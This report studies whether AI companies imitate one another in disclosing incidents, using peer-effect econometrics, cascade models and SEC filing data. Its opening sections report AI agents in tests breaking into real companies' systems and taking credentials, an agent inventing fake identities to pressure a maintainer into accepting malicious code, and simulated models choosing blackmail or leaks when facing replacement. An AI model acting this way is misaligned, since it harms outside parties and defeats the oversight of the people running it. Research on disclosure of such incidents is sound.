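# Imitation and herd behavior in how AI labs disclose incidents

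## What AI companies publish when something goes wrong

AI companies publish accounts of their models' failures in blog posts, test reports and policy documents. Between July 21 and August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that models under test had reached the open internet and broken into other organizations' systems. Meta compared its case to "previously-reported instances with other companies" in a statement included in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

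Disclosures that come so close together and sound so alike suggest that companies may be copying one another. Imitation means that a company discloses an incident, or words its disclosure a certain way, because another company did so first. But the similarities could also have a common cause. Companies that hire the same contractors, use the same test methods and answer to the same laws may have the same accidents and independently report them in the same way. To weigh the two explanations, we first need to define what counts as an incident and what companies could copy.

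### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts against real systems or people without authorization. A company makes an incident disclosure when it publishes an account of an incident involving its own model. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

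Other definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. For the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, limited the word "incident" to events that lead to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. They called an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, and counted near misses as hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, kept both definitions as the basis for a reporting form with 29 criteria. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, saw no consensus as of July 2025 and counted near misses as incidents. They defined a hazard as a condition of the system that exists before anything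 happens.

The choice of definition affects how real cases are classified. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, describes one such case in its *Incident Report*. An agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The event is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under Wei and Heim's. It is also an incident under the definition used in this report, because the agent acted against a real person without authorization. Two companies with identical records could truthfully report different numbers of incidents by using different definitions.

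From here on, this report uses "hazard" as Wei and Heim do, to mean a condition that makes an incident possible. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration that neither the company nor its contractor knew about gave the test machines live internet access. That access was a hazard from the first day, whether or not a model ever used it.

A test finding is different from a real incident because the model behaves badly in a simulation, where no real person or system is affected. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which 16 models worked in simulated companies and sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement. Writers do not always separate test findings from real harm. Wei and Heim include the same experiment in a list of high-profile cases of harm, alongside real crimes.

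A $25.6 million financial scam that AI systems helped carry out belongs in a misuse report, a company's account of people who used its models to do harm. The OECD also counts harm from deliberate misuse as an incident, but there is good reason to treat misuse separately in a study of disclosure. A company reporting misuse can point to an outside offender, while an incident disclosure concerns the company's own model and often its own mistakes, so the two probably differ greatly in how much publishing them harms the company.

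### Four kinds of document

Information about incidents, hazards and test findings reaches the public mainly through four kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Main readers | Must it be public by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident post | The company whose model was involved | Days or weeks after the company learns of the event | Affected organizations, security staff, press | No AI-specific duty to publish |
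| System card | The developer of the model | With the release of a new model | Customers, researchers, regulators | In California, a report with similar content |
| Outside evaluation report | An organization other than the developer that tests the model | Before or after a release | The developer, then researchers and the public | No general duty |
| Safety framework | The developer | At any time; the developer revises it now and then | Regulators, researchers, the public | In California, for the largest developers |

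A company's first post about an incident is seldom complete. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary when it reported on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, it updated the same page to say that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a longer account on August 26. Meta first published a short statement and promised a report later. Anyone comparing the wording of two companies' posts therefore has to specify which version of each they are using, since a later version may include phrases that others were already using by then.

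System cards descend from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) dates the first version of that proposal to 2018 and describes a model card as a short, readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued that risk arises from the whole system of data, model and product, and that documentation should cover all of it. In March 2023, OpenAI used the name "system card" for a long report on GPT-4's dangers and on what outside experts had found when they probed the model before release.

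Sidhpurwala and colleagues record that by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for their leading models, Google preferred model cards, and Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes" that served much the same purpose. No standard governs the contents, so the fact that two companies both publish "system cards" is weak evidence that they follow the same practice. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 includes outside evaluators' tests of the model's autonomy.

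System cards also miss some models, because companies publish them with a release. OpenAI wrote that the most capable model in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype, never intended for the public. One of the three models in Anthropic's post was also an internal prototype. A model that is never released may never get a card, and then outsiders can learn what it did only from an incident post.

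Outside evaluation reports are often less independent than they look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who give evaluators non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can give the developer substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. AISI's report on the fake identities is unusual because the evaluator disclosed an incident from its own laboratory. The incident involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the decision to publish did not rest with either company alone.

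The newest of the four is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Companies write these frameworks before anything goes wrong, but they can also apply them after an incident. OpenAI said it would take the Hugging Face case to its internal safety bodies under the Preparedness Framework once its review was complete.

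The law requires companies to publish some of these documents but not others. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a public report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has no mandate to share the reports with the public. The California act and a New York act that takes effect in 2027 require reports of a narrow class of grave events, also without a duty to publish them. Companies therefore have the most discretion over their public incident posts, so this is where the example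 of other companies can influence them most.

### Three things a company can copy

A company can copy others in whether it discloses an incident, when it does so, or what form and wording it uses. It can copy one of these without copying the rest.

Suppose a developer called Alder reports on a Monday that its model sent emails to strangers during a test. By Friday, three other developers have reported similar events. Birch had known about its own case since the spring and had decided to keep quiet, but it changes its mind after seeing customers react calmly to Alder's news. Its staff write their report from scratch. Cedar had always planned to publish, and had set a date in the following month, but it publishes early so that its bad news comes out while attention is on Alder. A contract requires Dogwood to publish within thirty days of any incident, and Friday is the thirtieth day. Its staff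 are in a hurry, so they copy Alder's headings and its phrase "an isolated misconfiguration".

Birch would not have published its disclosure without Alder, whereas Alder had no influence on whether or when Dogwood published. Comparing the text of the four posts would suggest the opposite, because Dogwood's wording matches Alder's and Birch's post looks the most independent of the other three.

The three things also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Anyone can read the wording. Timing is only partly visible, because what matters is how long the company took to publish after learning of the event, and it may not say when it learned. Even the publication date can be slightly uncertain. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* dates Meta's disclosure to a Wednesday, while ABC News dates it to the Thursday. A decision is the hardest to see, and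 usually only people at the company can say why they made it.

### Why silence is hard to read

If a fifth developer, Elm, publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell why. Elm may have had no incident. It may have had one and never looked for it, or looked and missed it. It may also have found the incident and kept it private, or reported it in confidence to a regulator.

Anthropic was silent about its incidents until late July 2026 because nobody had looked for them. The earliest dated from April, but the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to start searching old test records on July 23. It went through 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations it had reached by the time of its post had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, but Lemieux and Abouzeid count four, including one that the first scan missed.

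Deliberate silence is harder to document because, when it succeeds, the public never learns of the incident. The incentives favour silence. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), a study of two public incident databases, notes that reporting to them is voluntary and brings no reward, so under-reporting is likely. Outside testing does not solve this problem because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

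Incident databases are an incomplete substitute for company disclosure because most of their entries come from the press, so they miss incidents the press never hears about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, lists this among its limitations, along with a tilt towards large, English-speaking companies. The filings are also hard to interpret. When one omits the relevant risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. Reports from users are incomplete too. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects posts on X about AI systems that seemed to scheme, and concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest. How much higher is impossible to determine without the developers' internal monitoring data.

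A company that discloses incidents can look worse than a rival that stays silent. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents mixes together how often AI systems do harm, how many people use them and how readily people report the harm. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries, with one case each. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries cover many cases. One of those larger entries is based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. A company with the same problem that published no figure would have added nothing to the total.

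The number of companies that had an incident and did not disclose it is unknown, which makes imitation hard to assess. The three disclosures in the summer of 2026 may have come from the only three companies with something to report. If ten companies had incidents, it would be worth asking why the other seven did not follow.

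## How to tell copying from a common cause

The economist Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compared telling imitation from a common cause to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing of optics could watch for years without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or some outside signal moves both. Collecting more examples of similar behaviour doesn't help. We need to know how each explanation works, and then find a case where their predictions differ.

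### What else makes companies alike

A common cause can take at least four forms. A shared shock is an event that changes every company's situation at once, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A shared rule is a law or a regulator's instruction that many companies must follow. A shared supplier, such as a law firm, an auditor or a contractor that runs tests for several developers, can give all its clients the same text or fault. Shared staff and methods make companies alike more slowly, as people take their habits to new jobs or developers adopt the same published tests.

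| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Followers publish after a leader, once they have had time to read it | Later texts repeat the leader's choices, including arbitrary ones | Usually a large or admired company |
| Shared shock | Everyone moves soon after the event | Same topics, different words | Whoever happens to publish next |
| Shared rule | Disclosures bunch around a deadline or start date | Terms from the rule itself | Whoever the rule reaches first |
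| Shared supplier | Clients move together, other companies don't | Near-identical passages among clients | Any client |
| Shared staff and methods | Companies grow alike over years | Same concepts and names of tests | The company where the people or methods started |

Real cases mix copying with common causes. Jones Walker, a US law firm, writes that peer benchmarking, or checking drafts against rivals' filings, often influences how companies draft the risk sections of their annual reports. If one law firm does this for ten clients, the similarity between their reports comes both from copying and from using the same law firm.

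Rules and copying are also hard to separate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sometimes sends a company a letter criticising its report. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter. These companies changed their risk sections more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk sections of the industry leader, a close rival or many peers. They may have copied the corrected reports or learned from the letters what the regulator wanted. After a letter to the industry leader, they also added more detail about their own business. Such detail is hard to copy, so the regulator's influence seems the better explanation for at least part of the change. Auditors can also pass on the regulator's influence. Bills et al. found that it spread among clients of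 the same audit office, in their footnotes on goodwill (the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets).

### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the difficulty the reflection problem. A simple version of the model behind it is:

y = a + b·(peers' average y) + c·x

Here y is how much a company discloses, such as the number of AI risks it adds to its annual report, and a is how much it would disclose in any case. The variable x is the company's exposure to some outside cause, and c is how strongly the company responds to that cause directly. The coefficient b is the strength of copying. If b is 0.5, a company adds half a risk for each risk its peers add on average.

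Every company in the group behaves according to the same formula, so the peers' average depends on it too. Averaging both sides and solving gives, for any b below 1:

average y = (a + c·average x) / (1 − b)

An outsider who sees only the averages can't work out b and c separately, because a larger b with a smaller c can give the same averages.

Suppose a is 0 in two industries and a shock reaches every company, so x is 1. In the first industry, copying is strong and the direct response is weak, with b and c both at 0.5. Each company adds half a risk in response to the shock, then another quarter because its peers have added half, then an eighth, and so on until the total reaches 1. In the second industry, nobody copies, so b is 0, but the direct response is twice as strong, with c at 1, so each company adds one risk on its own. Both industries average one new risk per company.

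| | Strong copying (b = 0.5, c = 0.5) | No copying (b = 0, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average when the shock reaches everyone | 1 | 1 |
| One company that the shock misses, in a large group that it hits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average when the shock reaches everyone but no company can see the others' reports | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row shows why the difference matters for policy. If companies reported only to a regulator, in confidence, they could no longer copy one another. The average report would shrink by half in the first industry and stay the same in the second.

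*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), a survey of methods, explains that Manski's model also allows for the influence of peers' characteristics, as well as their behaviour. For example, a company might warn investors about chatbots because its rivals' chatbots have caused harm, even if those rivals have disclosed nothing. Separating this influence from copying and shared causes takes very strong assumptions, which are unrealistic in many settings.

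Researchers also need to know beforehand whose behaviour each company follows. Manski showed that data on behaviour alone can't reveal this. Meta, for example, might follow OpenAI, Alphabet or other social media companies. An estimate of b based on the wrong group could suggest copying where there was none.

### Evidence that can separate them

The second row of the table suggests the most useful test, which is to find a shock that reaches some companies and misses others. If the companies it missed change their disclosures anyway, they are probably responding to their peers. *Institutional ownership, peer pressure and voluntary disclosures* (2017) used the cut-off between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 stock indexes as such a shock. Companies just below the cut-off have many more institutional investors than very similar companies just above it, because of how index funds invest. The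 study found that peers affect voluntary disclosure. *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions* (Seo, 2020) also found that disclosures by companies in an industry lead others to disclose, especially when they are uncertain about their strategy. Copying is therefore a realistic explanation for AI disclosures, though neither study was about AI.

The order of events also helps, particularly when a decision can't be reversed, as with publishing an incident. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) shows that researchers can separate peer influence from shared causes in a large network if they know who acted first. The results are less reliable in small groups, and the leading AI developers are a very small group. Researchers also need to know how long copying takes, because a test that looks for copying a year later will miss a company that copies within a week.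 In the working paper *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) warned that researchers usually assume a time lag without evidence for it.

A consistent leader would also be some evidence of copying. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, Leary and Roberts (2014) found that smaller, less successful companies responded strongly to the financing decisions of larger, more successful ones, but not the reverse. A shared shock would not normally produce this one-way pattern. However, large companies might react to a shock sooner, so publishing first doesn't prove that others copied them.

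Partly overlapping peer groups can also help distinguish copying from a common cause. Suppose a small German software company follows a larger German rival, which follows American companies that the small one ignores. If an American lawsuit leads the American companies to disclose a new risk, and the warning then appears at the large German company and later at the small one, copying is a plausible explanation. De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Redaelli (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions through Partially Overlapping Peer Groups*, used overlaps of this kind among students and found that they were more likely to choose a major when many of their peers did. However, the results in *Identification of Peer Effects through Social Networks* (2007) depend on the assumption that hidden shared causes are either absent or the same for everyone in a connected group. The method faces a more basic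 problem with AI developers, who probably all read one another's disclosures, so their peer groups may differ too little for it to work.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than matching facts are. Two companies that describe the same software fault will naturally use some of the same words, but they are unlikely to get the same date wrong independently. But a shared error shows only that the texts have a common source, which could be a law firm's template unless the mistake clearly began at one of the companies.

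Dated internal drafts, emails and minutes could settle many cases by showing whether a company had decided to publish before its rival did, and what its text looked like at the time. Manski concluded that data on behaviour alone are too weak to support strong conclusions about social influence, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons. Researchers can't randomly assign incidents to AI developers, so they have to rely on the accounts. One of the few available is Anthropic's statement that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search of old test records. This is direct evidence that one company's disclosure influenced another's decision to look for incidents, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have published the same findings anyway.

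### What securities filings cover

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, includes a test of copying on a much larger set of companies. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and compared them with 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies. The filings were 3,334 annual reports, 7,604 quarterly reports and 7,291 current reports, which companies file when something important happens.

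Companies must describe their material risks in these filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers used language models, checked against a human coder, to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. For each incident, they then looked at whether the company had warned about that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report.

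Most incidents were excluded, 6,771 because no company involved filed with the SEC and another 329 because there was no suitable filing before or after the incident. The remaining 1,901 divided as follows.

| When the company's filings disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

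Even these figures favor the companies, because a very general warning could count as a match. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, one of the two coders judged that 43 matches rested on such general warnings.

Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which AI systems made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media or the concentration of power. Alphabet, for example, had one incident of each kind in November 2024. In its filings, Alphabet had warned of harmful AI content, which covered the case of its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die. It had given no warning that matched the other incident, in which changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent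 Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By luck alone, 29% of the harms to society would have had an earlier warning, but only 1% did. The gap between system failures and harms to society also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet had already disclosed the risk type in 66% of its system failures and 0% of its harms to society. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and 0% for Microsoft.

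The researchers' explanation is that companies tend to include a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it, and harm to society as a whole rarely gives any one person a claim. If they are right, companies can leave out the same risks without looking at one another, and the common cause would be that they apply the same legal test to similar businesses.

Incidents seldom led companies to say more about the risk in their filings. Among the 845 covered incidents, companies left the relevant warning unchanged in 378 cases and revised it without adding anything about the risk in another 368. Of all 1,901 incidents, only 23 led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved, and companies themselves reported 33. Eight companies accounted for 87% of the incidents whose risk type appeared in filings. Among these eight, Tesla had given earlier warning in 93% of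 its cases and Meta in 41%.

The share of incidents with no matching warning either before or after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A study of imitation needs to explain why so many companies added AI warnings during those years.

### Did companies follow one another or ChatGPT?

The researchers reasoned that if companies learned from early disclosers, a new warning should spread gradually after the first company published it. If companies were responding to a shared shock, they should all add the warning at about the same time, however long ago it first appeared. For every quarter from 2016 to the third quarter of 2026, the researchers recorded which risk types each company's current filings disclosed.

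Microsoft disclosed five types of AI harm in August 2018, including discrimination, privacy and false information, but at the end of 2022 no more than 5% of companies disclosed any one of them. Then warnings of many types rose together. At the end of 2022, 13% of companies disclosed at least one AI harm. Two years later the share was 46%, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 57%. Only one company had warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons at the end of 2022, compared with 45% of companies by the end of the study.

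The data contain 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% in the first quarter of 2024. The researchers concluded that companies had added the warnings at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release, rather than copying them from the first companies to disclose them.

British data support the idea of a shared shock. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found that the share of UK-listed companies' annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. An SEC rule can't easily explain a similar jump under another country's reporting rules. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore makes a good case that ChatGPT, or the wider rush into AI that followed it, started the wave of disclosures, but a weaker case that companies didn't copy one another afterwards.

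One reason is that the test checks whether companies follow the first discloser, while the reflection formula describes companies following the average. Before 2023 that average was very low. If 5% of companies disclose a risk and b is 0.5, copying adds only 2.5 percentage points. With the same b, copying would add far more once ChatGPT had raised the average. Strong copying is therefore compatible with both the years when Microsoft had few followers and the sudden rise later.

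The dates are also consistent with copying. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and companies whose financial year ends in December published annual reports in early 2023. The largest burst, in early 2024, therefore came in the second season of annual reports after the release, not the first as the study says, and companies could by then read what others had written a year earlier. The delay doesn't prove that they copied, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and many companies may not yet have known how it would affect them.

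Copying could also have happened within a single season. The study records each company's position at the end of the quarter, so a company that filed in late January and another that copied it in early March appear to have acted together. The peer benchmarking that Jones Walker describes could easily happen in that interval. The filings have exact dates, so a closer study could test whether companies that filed late in the season used the wording of those that filed early. General phrases would still be hard to trace to a source, and the text of a disclosure can't establish a company's motives, as Karasan (2026) points out in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*.

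Two other figures in the study are of little use as evidence about imitation. Only 6% of the 972 first disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the company itself within the previous 12 months, whereas 98% followed one at another company. The second figure is high because incidents were so common that almost any date on which a company chose to add a warning would have come after some other company's incident. The researchers accept that this makes learning from peers impossible to separate from a common shock. The figure also counts peers' incidents, not their disclosures. A company that learns from news of a rival's accident is responding to the accident, whether or not the rival disclosed it. The 6% does suggest that a company's own incidents were rarely the trigger, but we would expect that under either copying or a common shock.

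### The AI developers missing from the data

*Whose Risks Count?* covers only companies that file with the SEC, and its data end on September 30, 2026. It therefore omits several of the most important AI developers. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the companies outside the study that appear most often. Of the three developers that disclosed hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, only Meta was filing regular reports with the SEC.

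This is beginning to change. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic published its first risk section for investors on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. The section warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing in June, a week after Anthropic announced its own plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). Later that month, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported that the listing might not happen until 2027.

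OpenAI's filings could provide an unusually good test. US rules require a company to publish its confidential drafts before it starts marketing its shares. The June draft would show which risks OpenAI described before it could read Anthropic's public version, and later drafts would show what it added afterwards. Some of those additions might still come from SEC comments or the July incidents, so researchers would need to check the wording and date of each change before attributing it to copying.

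## Why a company might wait for others before disclosing

Dated drafts could show that a company changed its disclosure after reading a rival's, but they might not show why. The company may have thought its rival knew something it didn't, feared making a mistake that nobody else made, or held back bad news until admitting it would do less damage. Economists have modelled all three motives, with different assumptions about what a company can see and what it wants to protect.

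### Learning from other companies' choices

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person has a tip for B but sees the first person choose A. The two cancel out, so she goes by the starting odds and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, is in the same position she was in, and also picks A. All 100 people end up at A, although B is almost certainly better.

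Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently built a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an informational cascade, a person's best choice is to follow earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. Nobody in the model wants to conform for its own sake.

The same can happen with disclosure. Suppose several companies have each had an incident, and none knows whether customers and regulators will tolerate an admission. At the start, both possibilities are equally likely. Each company has a private signal, perhaps a conversation with a large customer, that is right 70% of the time. The companies decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. A company whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

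The first company discloses if its signal is good, so the second can work out what that signal was. If the second has a bad signal, the evidence is balanced and it stays silent, so two disclosures in a row reveal two good signals. A third company with a bad signal then has two good signals against one bad. That puts the chance that disclosure is tolerated at 70%, so it discloses anyway. Because the third company would disclose whatever its signal, the fourth learns nothing from it and faces the same choice.

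| First two decisions | Probability if disclosure really is tolerated | What the third company does |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Discloses whatever its signal |
| Both stay silent | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Stays silent whatever its signal |
| One of each | 42% | Follows its own signal, as if it were first |

After a split the process starts again, so the chance that a cascade goes the wrong way is 9 / (49 + 9), or about 15.5%. In general, for signals that are right with probability p, it is:

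(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The rule for ties greatly affects how often cascades end in the wrong choice. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin, so the second company's disclosure is weaker evidence that it had a good signal. Under this rule, about 25% of cascades are wrong at the same 70% accuracy.

A company that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others still helps. The group loses accuracy because companies never see some of one another's signals. If nine companies pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a hundred companies would almost never be wrong. Banerjee found that people in his model might all agree, before knowing their place in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

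A respected leader can cause the industry to be wrong more often. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, uses the term "fashion leaders" for people whom others believe to be better informed. If the first company's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later company defers to the first. The whole industry then relies on a single signal and is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% when all the companies were equally well informed. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from least to most senior.

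Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence started them. Suppose two companies have disclosed and a regulator then reprimands one of them. If the reprimand is as informative as one private signal, the next company with a bad signal has two good signals and two bad ones, counting its own. It then follows its own signal and stays silent. A cascade can therefore produce a burst of disclosures that ends abruptly.

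These models fix the order in which people act, so nobody can choose to wait. Chamley and Gale (1994) let people decide when to act. Brown (2005) applies this to companies in *Herd Behavior in Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*. Each company has a reason to wait and learn from the others, and those with the clearest evidence in favour of disclosure go first. The rest follow if many go early, but disclosure stops if few or none do.

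### When nobody can see a decision to stay silent

The example above assumes that a company knows when a rival has decided to stay silent. Real companies see only disclosures and can't tell why a rival is silent.

Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, studied a version of the cascade model in which people see how many others have acted, but not how many have declined, and don't know their own place in the queue. The signals are again right 70% of the time. In this model, rational people can fall into a cascade of action but never into one of inaction. If every company that saw no disclosures stayed silent regardless of its signal, nobody would ever disclose. The lack of disclosures would then carry no information, so a company with a good signal would do better to disclose.

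Starting a cascade of disclosure also takes more disclosures in a larger group. In a group of three, a company with a bad signal should ignore it after seeing two others disclose, but in a group of ten, it should wait until it has seen four.

The researchers tested this with 195 people, mostly students, in groups of 3, 10 or 19. Participants stated in advance what they would do for each signal and each number of earlier movers, which showed when someone would ignore a signal. In groups of ten where nobody had yet moved, 51% of the choices were to hold back regardless of the signal, and 46% of those with a good signal went ahead, compared with 71% in groups of three. People in the larger groups treated the absence of action as stronger evidence than it was.

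The students lost little by this mistake, though, because in a group of ten, the odds favour acting by only 1.03 to 1 when someone has a good signal and sees no one else act. If managers reason as the students did, an industry could stay silent for a long time even though many of its members privately think disclosure would be safe.

Everyone in the experiment had a decision to make, but an AI company has to decide whether to disclose only if it has had an incident. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) models people who come upon an opportunity at random times and see only those who took it. The longer no one acts, the more likely it is that someone had the chance and declined. In this model, unlike that of Cavatorta and colleagues, people can settle into inaction even when acting would be right. A company that finds an incident after years of silence in its industry therefore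 has more reason to suspect that others kept quiet than a company that finds one in the first month of a new kind of test.

### Being wrong together

Managers may also follow others to protect their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about how the labor market judges them may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Able managers can make the same mistake because some events are impossible to predict, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent.

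An invented example shows the size of the effect. Half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which half. All able managers get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. Each of the other managers gets a separate random signal, which is right half the time. Two managers decide in turn whether to disclose an incident, and it later becomes clear which decision was right. If outsiders assume that both managers followed their own signals, they estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

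| | Same decision as the first manager | Different decision |
|---|---|---|
| The second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| The second manager was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Suppose the first manager has disclosed and the second has a signal against it. With one signal each way, either could be right. If the second manager stays silent, outsiders' expected estimate is the average of 53% and 13%, or 33%. Disclosing raises it to about 56%. Outsiders may eventually realise that the second manager always copies. They then learn nothing from agreement and their estimate stays at 50%, which is still better for the manager than the 33% expected from staying silent.

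In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that reputational herding does not depend on able managers getting related signals, except in degenerate cases. Managers could therefore herd to protect their reputations even in a field where able managers don't all make the same mistakes.

The wish to share blame can lead a manager to copy rivals' silence as well as their disclosures, but silence offers less protection. A manager who disclosed alongside three rivals can point to them if it goes badly, but one whose silence comes to light can share the blame only if outsiders know that the rivals also had incidents they didn't disclose.

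In *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, Tse and Tucker (2010) expected managers to warn of a profit shortfall soon after their peers did, so that it would look less like their own fault and more like the result of industry conditions. They found that companies did bring their warnings forward after peers had warned. They also tested whether warnings clustered because of shocks that hit several companies at once or because companies learned from the content of peers' warnings, and concluded that the clustering came mainly from herding.

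Profit warnings are the closest parallel to incident disclosure in the accounting research, because a company that issues one is admitting something that reflects badly on it. But a company with falling profits must report them soon anyway, so a warning mostly changes when the news comes out, while an AI company may be able to keep an incident private indefinitely.

### Waiting for an admission to become cheaper

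A company might also wait because the consequences of disclosing depend on whether another company has already done so. This counts as imitation if the company would not have disclosed without the other's example, but it isn't herding in the strict sense, since the company relies on its own judgment throughout.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 if it is the only one to admit an incident, but 5 if a rival has already done so, because reporters and customers then see the problem as industry-wide. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of being exposed and losing 20, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6.

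| | No rival has disclosed | A rival has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosing | 10 | 5 |
| Expected cost of silence | 6 | 6 |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Disclosure |

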